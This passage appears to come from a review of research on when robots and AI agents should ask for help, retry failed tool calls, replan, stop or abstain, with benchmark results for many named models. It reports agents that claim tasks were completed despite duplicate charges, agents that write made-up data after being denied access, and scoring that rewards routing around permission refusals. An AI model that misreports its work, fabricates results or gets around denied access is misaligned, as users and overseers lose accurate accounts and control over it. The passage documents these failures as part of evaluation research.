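Some robots need help even when nothing has gone wrong. The CoBots, office robots that Veloso, Rosenthal and others developed, have no arms, so they ask passers-by to press elevator buttons or put things in their baskets (*An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, 2019). This lets a fairly simple robot work throughout a building, but the robot can get stuck at an elevator if nobody comes past.

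A robot can improve its chances of getting help by choosing whom to ask. Siwek and Świetlicka describe a 2012 study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which an office robot chose by estimating which occupants were available. VADER asks the nearest person, which is simpler but can interrupt a conversation when someone slightly farther away is free.

If nobody responds, the robot can wait in a safe state, ask someone else or eventually make the decision itself, as Scerri and colleagues designed their meeting assistants to do. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that someone always answers.

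Interruptions can be especially harmful in hospitals, where studies have linked interruptions of nurses to medication errors. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a field study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented it, depending on the staff's workload and how much the robot interrupted them.

Siwek and Świetlicka studied the timing of such interruptions by simulating two delivery robots in a hospital, using 33,079 real transport requests. Staff had to load and unload the robots, and sometimes clean them. A program assigned each request to a robot or a human transporter, and was designed to keep delays low while allowing for the help the robots would need.

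Under this program, 46 percent of robot deliveries began when every transporter was busy, compared with 18 percent when the same number of deliveries went to robots at random. Because the robots were slower than people, sending one was most attractive when no person was free, which was also the worst time for a robot to ask for help.

Under one rule, a robot was sent only when idle staff could help it. This halved requests for help and slightly reduced delays, mainly because the robots were used less. Average delays were lowest when people carried everything. These results depend on assumed times for loading, cleaning and other work, but they show how a robot can add to the workload it is supposed to reduce.

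### Learning when help is worth the interruption

Even a person who is free may not be able to help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider both its own chance of making progress and the likely benefit of human help. The robot explores an unfamiliar area, and a remote supervisor can guide it by marking points on a map.

The robot learned from 134 simulated missions. It received a reward when a request led to useful help and a penalty when the help brought no progress, or when nobody responded and the robot managed anyway. It could therefore learn to avoid unnecessary requests and requests that people were unlikely to answer well.

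Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check objects that the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch its movements constantly. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, it used what it had learned to decide when to ask.

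| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned requests, the robot asked for help about once every 56 seconds, compared with once every 35 seconds under the fixed rule, and it explored 14 percent more. People's workload was highest when the robot never asked, probably because they had to keep checking whether it was stuck. Several participants said the alerts were most useful when they were busy with the other task.

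People didn't trust the robot more when it used learned requests, and they rated its alerts as no more useful than the fixed rule's. Most participants were new to supervising robots, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

In a separate simulation with helpers modeled on real people, the robot with learned requests took an average of 29 seconds to recover with an expert's guidance and 41 seconds with a novice's. The helpers always responded immediately, so the extra 12 seconds came entirely from worse guidance.

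## Benchmark tests of retrying in software agents

Most software agents act by sending requests to other programs over a network, which can lose either the request or the reply. Suppose an agent asks a code-hosting service to create an issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The request times out, so the agent searches for the issue, and the service returns "not found". The agent has to decide whether to send the request again.

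### What "not found" can mean

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that fit this evidence. The request may have failed before it ran. It may still be running, in which case the issue will appear later. Or it may have finished, but the search uses slightly outdated records. The table shows how many issues exist in the end.

| Response | Request never ran | Request still running | Request finished but not yet visible |
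|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. Without one, retrying creates a duplicate issue in two of the three situations, and not retrying leaves the issue missing in the other. If the request were a payment, a duplicate would be a second charge, and even a small chance of that can make asking a person the better choice, as with the robot that might deliver two tablets.

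### When a retry is justified

Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company, describes how keys work in practice. The agent's software creates a key and sends it with the request. In the first version of Stripe's interface, the service saves its response, and any retry with the same key gets that saved response instead of causing a second charge. If the retry has different details, such as a new amount, the service returns an error. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new, so a late retry could cause a second charge.

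Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified in either of two cases:

- The original request carried a key, and the service guarantees that repeating the request with that key will have no further effect.
- Every possibility consistent with the evidence rules out both that the original request has taken effect and that it will do so later.

A "not found" from a search that may be out of date doesn't satisfy the second condition. A lookup of the original request's status can satisfy it, if the lookup distinguishes a permanent failure from a request that is still pending. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't match the retry to an original request that had no key.

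RetryBench scores separately whether the decision to retry was justified, regardless of the result, how many effects the retry left, and whether the agent completed the task. A test that checked only the final state would reward a lucky guess, because an unprotected retry creates exactly one issue if the original request failed. Counting only duplicates would reward an agent that never retries.

### How a label changed one model's choice

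In RetryBench's main study, three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, each had to make one decision after a timeout and a "not found" result. The four tasks were starting an automated workflow, creating an issue, publishing a software release and posting a review comment. The prompt explained how keys worked and gave the original key. In most versions it also showed a second key that offered no protection, as might happen if a key from another operation turned up in a log. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

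Sol and Terra reused the original key in all 40 decisions with every wording. Luna's choices depended on how the prompt described the second key:

| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

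The last two wordings caused no duplicates, but with the "unrelated" label Luna left almost half of its tasks unfinished, which a count of duplicates would not show. Liu and colleagues then tried three new phrasings of each description. Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrase contained "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it contained a neutral term such as "another key string". The word "recovery" may suggest that the key is meant to be used.

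A second study offered no key and changed the order of the possible actions. Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list, but both still retried more than half the time. In this study, Liu and colleagues didn't tell the models that the search might be out of date, so they don't treat these retries as mistakes.

RetryBench is good evidence that a label can change a model's decision, but it is not good evidence of how often agents make such mistakes in practice. This is because it has four invented tasks, its simulated service always honors a valid key, and waiting never brings new information.

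### Limbo: following the agent through a whole task

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces Limbo, a benchmark in which agents can check again, wait, or ask for help. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. Because a refund doesn't undo the fact that a customer was charged twice, a hidden ledger records all effects, including those the agent later reverses.

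Limbo has twelve types of fault. Four of them produce a clear error, such as a service that is down or a renamed field, and call for a delay, a corrected request or a different plan. The other eight hide what happened:

- A timeout or a server error may appear whether or not the request took effect, which gives four types.
- A batch of database entries may stop halfway.
- A request that timed out may take effect later, either after 90 seconds or after a delay between 40 seconds and two hours. Li calls this a late commit.
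- The network may deliver a request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success message.

The study covers 25,930 runs. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, where the late commits came after 90 seconds. The first column of results combines lost replies, misleading server errors and partial batches, all of which an immediate check can reveal.

| Model | Check can reveal the outcome | Late commit | Request delivered twice |
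|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues cite late-commit rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that match Li's figures. The rates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 48 to 79 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 to 42 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined results because it completed only 87 percent of its planned runs.

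GPT-5.6 Sol appears much more careful in RetryBench, where it left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions in a supporting test. The tasks and settings differ, but a model that declines to retry at one point can still retry later in a longer task.

The six strongest models duplicated only 0.5 percent of requests whose reply was lost, because they usually checked whether the request had succeeded before retrying. This check doesn't prevent duplicates when the original request takes effect after the check. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published the announcement again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the original request, and the agent reported the task as completed.

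All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using records that showed a request only after a known delay. They waited that long after the error, but the delay starts when a request takes effect, and the original request took effect some time after the error. It was therefore still missing from the records when they checked.

### The on-call operator

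GPT-6 Astra asked for help when it encountered the same LinkedIn fault, and the announcement appeared only once. Limbo's simulated on-call operator looks up what actually happened to every request that returned an error and replies truthfully after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has finished.

Agents mostly asked the operator for help when they couldn't check for themselves whether a request had worked. One simulated platform, X, provided no list of posts to check. When a request to post on X had taken effect or would later do so, the stronger models asked for help in 87 percent of runs and created duplicates in 13 percent. For other requests without protection against repeats, the duplicate rate was 28 percent when agents could check up-to-date records and 31 percent when the records lagged. Being able to check thus led agents to trust a check that couldn't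 show whether the request had taken effect or still would.

A real operator might be slower or might not know the answer either. In a smaller test where the operator never replied, the duplicate rate was 26 percent, compared with 28 percent when the operator was available.

### Why checking cannot always settle the matter

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once if it can run arbitrarily late. The proof considers a request without a key that times out, and compares the case where it never runs with the case where it runs after a long delay.

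Suppose an agent always finishes a task within ten minutes, even when its original request is lost. To do so, it must resend the lost request within those ten minutes. If the request is instead delayed by an hour, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if it had been lost. The agent therefore resends it, and the original later creates a duplicate. A longer limit doesn't solve the problem, because the delay could be longer still.

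If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait until it has passed, allow for any lag in the records, and then check. With Limbo's fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking raised exactly-once success (finishing the task without repeating any action) from 39 to 99 percent. The results were much worse when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

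| Approach | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Tools accept keys for every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Li chose these delays, so the percentages would differ for real services. But keys have the advantage of not depending on the length of the delay.

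In another experiment, Li changed the tools to accept a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. Agents used one in 98 percent of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

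Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if the service supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 office tasks in which the reply to a completed request got lost. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53 percent of runs. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45 percent, because just three of the 12 services supported them. On those three, the agents recovered every time without a duplicate. Keeping a record of requests on the agent's side lowered the rate only from 53 to 52 percent, because the record couldn't show whether a request had taken effect.

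### Software that checks before every retry

The agents in Limbo chose whether to check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) instead puts the check in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an ambiguous result, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended effect exists. The check returns yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if the result is no. It also attaches a key. The check has to cover everything the action should have achieved, since an invoice may exist but lack its amount.

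Tests of the wrapper used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs in each condition. In the first task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent and raised task success from 64 to 100 percent. In the second, which was to record an invoice, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76 to 20 percent.

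The comparison favors the wrapper because the agents without it were told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried succeeded 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the full wrapper's 72 percent. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check, rather than the retry, produced most of the gain.

Li tried the same approach in Limbo with four models and found much less benefit. Exactly-once success rose from 59 to 62 percent for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four, and didn't improve for the others. Stronger models already check before they retry, and the wrapper's check can't find a request that is still on its way.

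A more elaborate wrapper also attached keys where the tools accepted them, allowed for lagging records, blocked repeats it couldn't verify and warned the model when an outcome was unknown. This raised MAI-Code's success rate to 76 percent but backfired with GPT-6 Sol. According to the warning, the software would check before any identical retry. After late commits, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 percent of runs, down from 12 percent, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent.

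### When the outcome does not exist yet

Even a perfect check cannot determine the outcome of a payment that has neither succeeded nor failed. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant who has to decide whether to ship an order while a card payment is pending. The payment processor, the accounts, the order system and the bank each keep their own records, and the messages that update them can arrive late, twice or never. The agent can query the payment's true status, but the answer is "unknown" until the payment settles or fails.

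In one case, the merchant submits a payment at 10 seconds and it settles at 300. The agent takes over at 120 seconds and must ship by 600. The message that should update the processor's records after settlement gets lost, so an agent that reads only those records may think the payment has failed and submit it again. Resubmitting with the original key has no further effect, but using a new key charges the customer twice. An agent that waits until 300 seconds and queries the true status can still ship on time.

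The 321 tasks include 45 pairs of orders that look identical when the agent takes over, although one payment will settle and the other will fail. Sharma used the tasks to compare simple handwritten policies. Because most payments settle, a policy that shipped at the first sign of payment handled 65.7 percent of all tasks correctly, the second-best result among policies without inside information. But it had the largest average loss on the paired orders, $254 per order.

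The best policy took no irreversible action until the true status was final. It handled 85.4 percent of tasks correctly and lost an average of $104 on the paired orders. Most of its remaining losses came from payments that settled or failed only after the shipping deadline, when the merchant had already lost the sale by waiting.

Sharma also tried three Gemini models on 86 runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the best policy's accuracy of 93.0 percent on those runs, but its average loss was about twice as high. The models queried the true status in nearly every run, although the prompt didn't tell them which tool to prefer. These results need confirmation, because the paper states, in a passage apparently left over from an earlier version, that its software has never called a model. The best policy depends on a status query that is always right, which many real services don't offer.

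### Whether larger models recover better

In Limbo, the weaker models made more duplicates than the stronger ones when a check could have revealed the outcome, but size was not the only difference between the models. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of the same open model, gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They ran each in three agent frameworks, the software that manages a model's calls to its tools, for 1,350 runs in total. They based the mix of faults on problem reports for 1,774 public tool projects.

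Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs, 91.1 percent compared with 95.6, though this difference could be due to chance. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage for either size. The choice of framework seemed to matter more, but the frameworks made different numbers of tool calls and so met different numbers of faults. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call this evidence suggestive.

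The study provides little evidence about retrying, because 91 percent of its fault mix was permanent faults, which no retry can fix. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. Sah and colleagues did study lost replies, and their larger model did no better there either. On tasks that both models could normally do, the 8-billion-parameter Llama recovered in 44.5 percent of runs and the 3-billion-parameter one in 54.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

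### Recovering a task with several steps

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule like RetryBench's to tasks with several steps, such as creating an invoice, updating a record and notifying the customer. The software keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence and blocks any action that could do new harm in one of them, however unlikely that situation is. For example, it can allow a retry while a key is valid but block it after the key expires. While an action is blocked, the agent can work on other steps, wait, undo a reversible step or hand the task to a person.

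The software certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every listed situation and will still hold after all pending requests finish. Two small open models each attempted 29 cases under these restrictions. Given only the evidence, they reached certified completion in 9 of 58 runs. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they reached it in 30 of 58. The software blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the recommendations and 123 with them, so the safety of these runs depended more on the software than on the models.

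A language model may not have been necessary. In a separate test on 37 cases, including those 29, simple rules completed 28 without one. The planning program also completed 28 but took about 70 times as long to choose its actions. Zhu and colleagues gave all of these methods a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which real services rarely provide.

In six of the 37 cases, both methods handed the task to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling that person what has definitely happened, what remains uncertain, what still needs doing and which actions are safe.

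### Where each protection belongs

The most important protection against duplicates belongs in the tool, because only the receiving service can recognize a repeated request. In Limbo, when a check couldn't reveal a request's outcome, the tool's design accounted for 81 percent of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis explained, and the choice of model accounted for 8 percent. Li recommends that tools accept keys for every action that isn't safe to repeat, let agents look up the status of each request, and publish the maximum delay that can occur.

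Common standards don't yet require tools to be safe to retry. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that repeating a call should be safe. The mark is only a hint and doesn't guarantee this.

The surrounding software should create one key for each intended action, store it and reuse it for every retry, so that the model can't forget or change it. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the company's software libraries can create keys and retry automatically. In Limbo, automatic retries without keys lowered exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent, because the software had often repeated a completed action before the model saw an error. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of agent program made little difference. Three widely used programs and a minimal one all had duplicate rates between 35 and 37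 percent, and all four rates fell to zero once the tools accepted keys.

The model's judgment matters most when a check can reveal what happened. For these faults, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation. Clear instructions also help. When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, duplicates on these faults rose from 12 to 22 percent of runs. If the tool offers neither a key nor a conclusive check, the model should ask for help or report the outcome as uncertain. Agents in Limbo rarely reported uncertainty. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a reader would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

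## Benchmark tests of replanning, stopping and asking in software agents

Retrying helps only if the same request can succeed later, but many tool errors are permanent. If a currency service has shut down, an agent can replan by getting the exchange rate from another service. If a payroll system denies the agent permission, neither a retry nor a reworded request will help, and the agent should stop and tell the user what happened. The agent can fix other errors itself, such as an empty field in a request.

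### Replanning around a broken tool

The right response to a permanent error depends on which other tools the agent has. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. An agent might have to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. It attempts each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault:

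| | Only the first call fails | Every call fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear error message** | "Service temporarily unavailable": retry | "Tool permanently removed": use another tool, or stop if there is none |
| **No error message** | Wrong data once: call the tool again | Wrong data every time: use another tool, or stop if there is none |

In a quarter of the tasks, no tool has a substitute. In another quarter, the agent can replace one step directly. The rest require it to replace a whole sequence of tools or to handle several such choices. When there are alternatives, the software breaks whichever one the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck.

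The table gives success rates for six of the nine models. In cells with two figures, the second is for agents warned in their instructions that tools might fail.

| Model | No fault | Clear, temporary | Clear, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
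| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 68% → 71% | 35% → 47% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% → 66% | 33% → 37% | 8% → 15% | 9% → 17% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57% | 37% → 44% | 23% → 25% | 10% → 9% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42% → 49% | 19% → 24% | 3% → 10% | 2% → 6% |

Replanning worked best when the agent could swap one step for another. With a clear, permanent error and no warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55 percent of tasks with a direct substitute but in 23 percent of tasks that required replacing a whole sequence of steps.

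Larger models were better at ordinary tasks but not much better at recovering from faults. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success when there were no faults and 4.9 points in recovery. This is only a rough guide to the effect of size, because the models come from several companies and differ in other ways.

Some of ToolMaze's permanent errors are refusals, such as "Access Forbidden" or "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". If an alternative exists, the agent gets credit for switching to it, just as it would after a breakdown. In real work, a refusal may reflect someone's decision that the agent shouldn't have the data at all, in which case getting it another way would be wrong. A high score for replanning therefore doesn't show that an agent respects denied permissions.

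### Stopping when there is no alternative

In ToolMaze, when a tool has failed permanently and has no substitute, the agent succeeds by stopping. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), which used ToolMaze in its own tests, describes the scoring rule. A run passes if the agent reaches the broken tool and then calls no other tool. A pass doesn't mean that the agent completed the user's task, or even that it explained the problem. An agent that went on to finish an unrelated part of the request before reporting the failure would not pass.

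Without a warning, none of the nine models stopped correctly in more than 9 percent of these runs when the error message was clear. In one example, the agent kept calling later tools after an earlier step had failed permanently. With the warning, the share of runs in which the model stopped correctly rose from 9 to 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 5 to 39 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 6 to 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

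In the "warning", Zhu and colleagues instructed the agent to check whether returned data made sense, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told it to stop and report the problem if nothing worked. The gains show that the models could recover more often than they did by default, and an operator can easily add such instructions. But the researchers gave the warning only in runs with a fault, so the test can't show whether it would also make agents reject good data or abandon sound plans.

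### Wrong data without an error message

A silent fault is harder to detect because the tool returns no error message. It returns data in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a confirmed booking with no confirmation number. An agent that expects only a well-formed reply will find no mismatch.

Even with the warning, models recovered far less often from silent faults than from faults with an error message. On average, they recovered from 81 percent of temporary faults with an error message and 28 percent of silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38 and 18 percent.

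In one run, the agent recognized that the data was corrupted but still passed it to the next tool.

Zhu and colleagues designed the wrong data to be detectable by common sense. A real service might instead return yesterday's share price, which looks reasonable. These results therefore probably overstate how well the same models would catch silent faults in real work.

One remedy is to check the data outside the model. Woo and colleagues describe work by Panthi and Abdelfattah in which, when a tool's result broke a rule, a monitor added a note naming the rule and the tools available for recovery. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models. The monitor can catch only violations of rules that somebody has written, such as "a price must be above zero".

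### The same error in a different place

Language-model agents receive separate messages from users and tools, and errors normally appear in the tool messages. Woo and colleagues tested whether models respond differently when the same error text appears elsewhere in the conversation.

Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only look up information, such as flight times. In each scenario, a tool call failed with an error that was temporary, fixable by changing the request, or impossible for the agent to fix. Half of the conversations kept the error in the tool message. In the other half, the researchers removed the failed call and its result, then described both in a note at the end of the user's message. They also tested each version with an added sentence of guidance, for example that the problem was temporary and a retry should work.

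The table shows how often three of the eight models chose correctly.

| Model and correct action | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: retry a temporary error | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B: stop after an unfixable error | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: retry a temporary error | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: stop after an unfixable error | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
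| Llama-3.1-8B: retry a temporary error | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: stop after an unfixable error | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers moved the error into a note, Qwen3-8B went from never retrying temporary errors to always retrying them. It also became worse at stopping, unless the note included guidance. Llama-3.1-8B almost never stopped in any of the four versions. Even with "Do not call any tool again" added, it stopped correctly in 0 of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put a new user message after it.

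A second study tested this arrangement with new scenarios. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of unfixable errors when they arrived in the usual tool message, 2 percent when the failed call was removed and a note added, and 100 percent when the failed call was kept and the same note came in a new user message. This last arrangement wasn't best for every model, and most of its average advantage over the earlier note came from the Llama models.

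The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions and tested one model at a time. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly in about 23 percent of cases when the error was in the tool message and 58 percent when the guidance was in a later user message. The sessions came from a single coding program, and many of the 30 points were close together, so the gain could differ in size elsewhere.

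An agent that doesn't stop when it is blocked can make up results. In a small test of whole tasks, two Qwen models had to fetch data from a service that always refused access. With the usual error messages, the smaller model reported the problem in 67 percent of runs and the larger in 50 percent. They also wrote a results file in 33 and 50 percent of runs, respectively, and the data had to be made up because the service never gave them access. When software later added a message telling the agent that it couldn't fix the problem and should inform the user, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and made up no data.

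This guidance named the correct action, so the experiments measure how well models follow advice, not how well they diagnose errors. In practice, software has to choose which advice to give. On ToolMaze, Woo and colleagues' program gave the right advice for 30 percent of clear errors, the wrong advice for 4 percent and none for the rest. It still raised success on these errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. An alternative that was given the exact type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better than the program. On another benchmark, the program made no measurable difference.

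### Why one test doesn't reveal a stable policy

The models' recovery policies changed when only the form of the message changed, so the first column of the table doesn't describe how each model recovers in general. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, because repeated runs gave exactly the same output. A measured rate of retrying or stopping therefore depends on the model, its instructions, its message format and the software around it.

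Woo and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may be steadier, but the ToolMaze warning and the label on a key in RetryBench changed their choices too. A company that changes its agent software should retest how the agent responds to errors, even if the model stays the same.

The table also shows why a single success rate can mislead. Qwen3-8B never retried after temporary errors, so its perfect record on unfixable errors may have come from a habit of giving up after any error. Llama-3.1-8B retried after nearly every error, whether or not retrying could help. A fair test has to penalize both giving up on temporary errors and retrying after unfixable ones.

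### Paired tests of acting and abstaining

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data means that it should refuse or ask for clarification.

Some problems are visible before the agent starts, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or the lack of a suitable tool. Others appear only during the work, such as a tool failure or conflicting evidence. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. The file is marked 2024, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025. The agent should point out the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

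For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the important action, and a language model judges whether the agent abstained in its final message. To pass the version in which it should abstain, the agent must not take the action and must explain why. An agent that stops silently fails here, though it can pass in ToolMaze.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always abstains scores zero. Random choices would score at most 25 percent. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, which means that in about 40 percent of pairs it abstained needlessly, failed to abstain when it should have, or did both. Thirteen models scored below 50 percent. An agent that was right 77 percent of the time on each version would score about 59 percent if its mistakes on the two versions were unrelated.

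The score gives the two mistakes equal weight, although a missing abstention can do much more harm. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels first, finds no suitable seat, and then accurately reports that it can't complete the request, but the user now has no flight. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. The agent could have avoided it by checking for seats before canceling.

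They also found that skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. This agrees with ToolMaze, where models that succeeded about equally often with working tools differed widely once a tool failed.

A language model wrote the tasks, although three people judged 94 to 98 percent of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models under test, so the judging could have favored it. Asking for clarification ends the run, so the benchmark can test whether an agent asked at the right time, but not whether anyone could have answered the question or whether the agent would have used the answer well.

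### Asking after a fixed number of failures

Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, studied an agent that got answers from real people. It played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. An attempt at a step failed if the agent ran out of time. The agent asked for help when the number of consecutive failures exceeded a fixed limit, so with a limit of three, it asked after the fourth failure.

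Some failures happened because the agent lacked knowledge. It might try to mine stone with its bare hands, which the game doesn't allow, or search for wood in a desert. The researchers trained a language model to question the human helper and turn the answers into a plan. This training affected only how the agent asked, because the fixed limit determined when it asked.

Ten experienced players each helped with 15 tasks. The table compares the agent alone, an agent that showed the helper a log of its actions, and the agent with the trained questioner.

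| Method | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Helper's time, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | 0 seconds |
| Action log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Trained questioner | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Good questions saved the helpers time and led to more successes. On hard tasks, the helper was involved for 6.3 percent of a run that lasted about 21 minutes. But timing started only when the helper began to read the request, so it left out the time the agent might wait for a busy person and the disruption to that person's other work.

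Wang and colleagues chose the limit by testing different values on two tasks. On the harder task, making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the helper's share of the time from nearly 30 to about 10 percent, but the success rate fell sharply above three. On the easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five. Three was therefore a compromise for these tasks, and another agent or kind of work would need its own limit.

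An agent that asks for help after a fixed number of failures treats every failure alike. If it is hitting stone with its bare hands, it will fail however often it tries, so it should ask as soon as it can tell that it lacks the right tool. An agent searching a forest for a rare plant may only need more time. An agent that estimates its need for help, for example with the running estimate of success described earlier, can tell these cases apart. It can also weigh how much harm another attempt might do.

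A count doesn't require accurate probabilities, which overconfident models often can't supply, and it makes the agent's requests predictable. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches. The closest evidence is the Spot robot study, in which learned requests did better than fixed time limits. Designers could also combine the two approaches, using a count as the upper limit but having the agent ask immediately when it is denied permission or is about to do something irreversible.

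### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

Some agents write notes about their runs and read them before later runs. This can help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but the agent may also learn to avoid a good choice that failed by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models for this tendency in 256 invented situations, each with two tools that did the same job.

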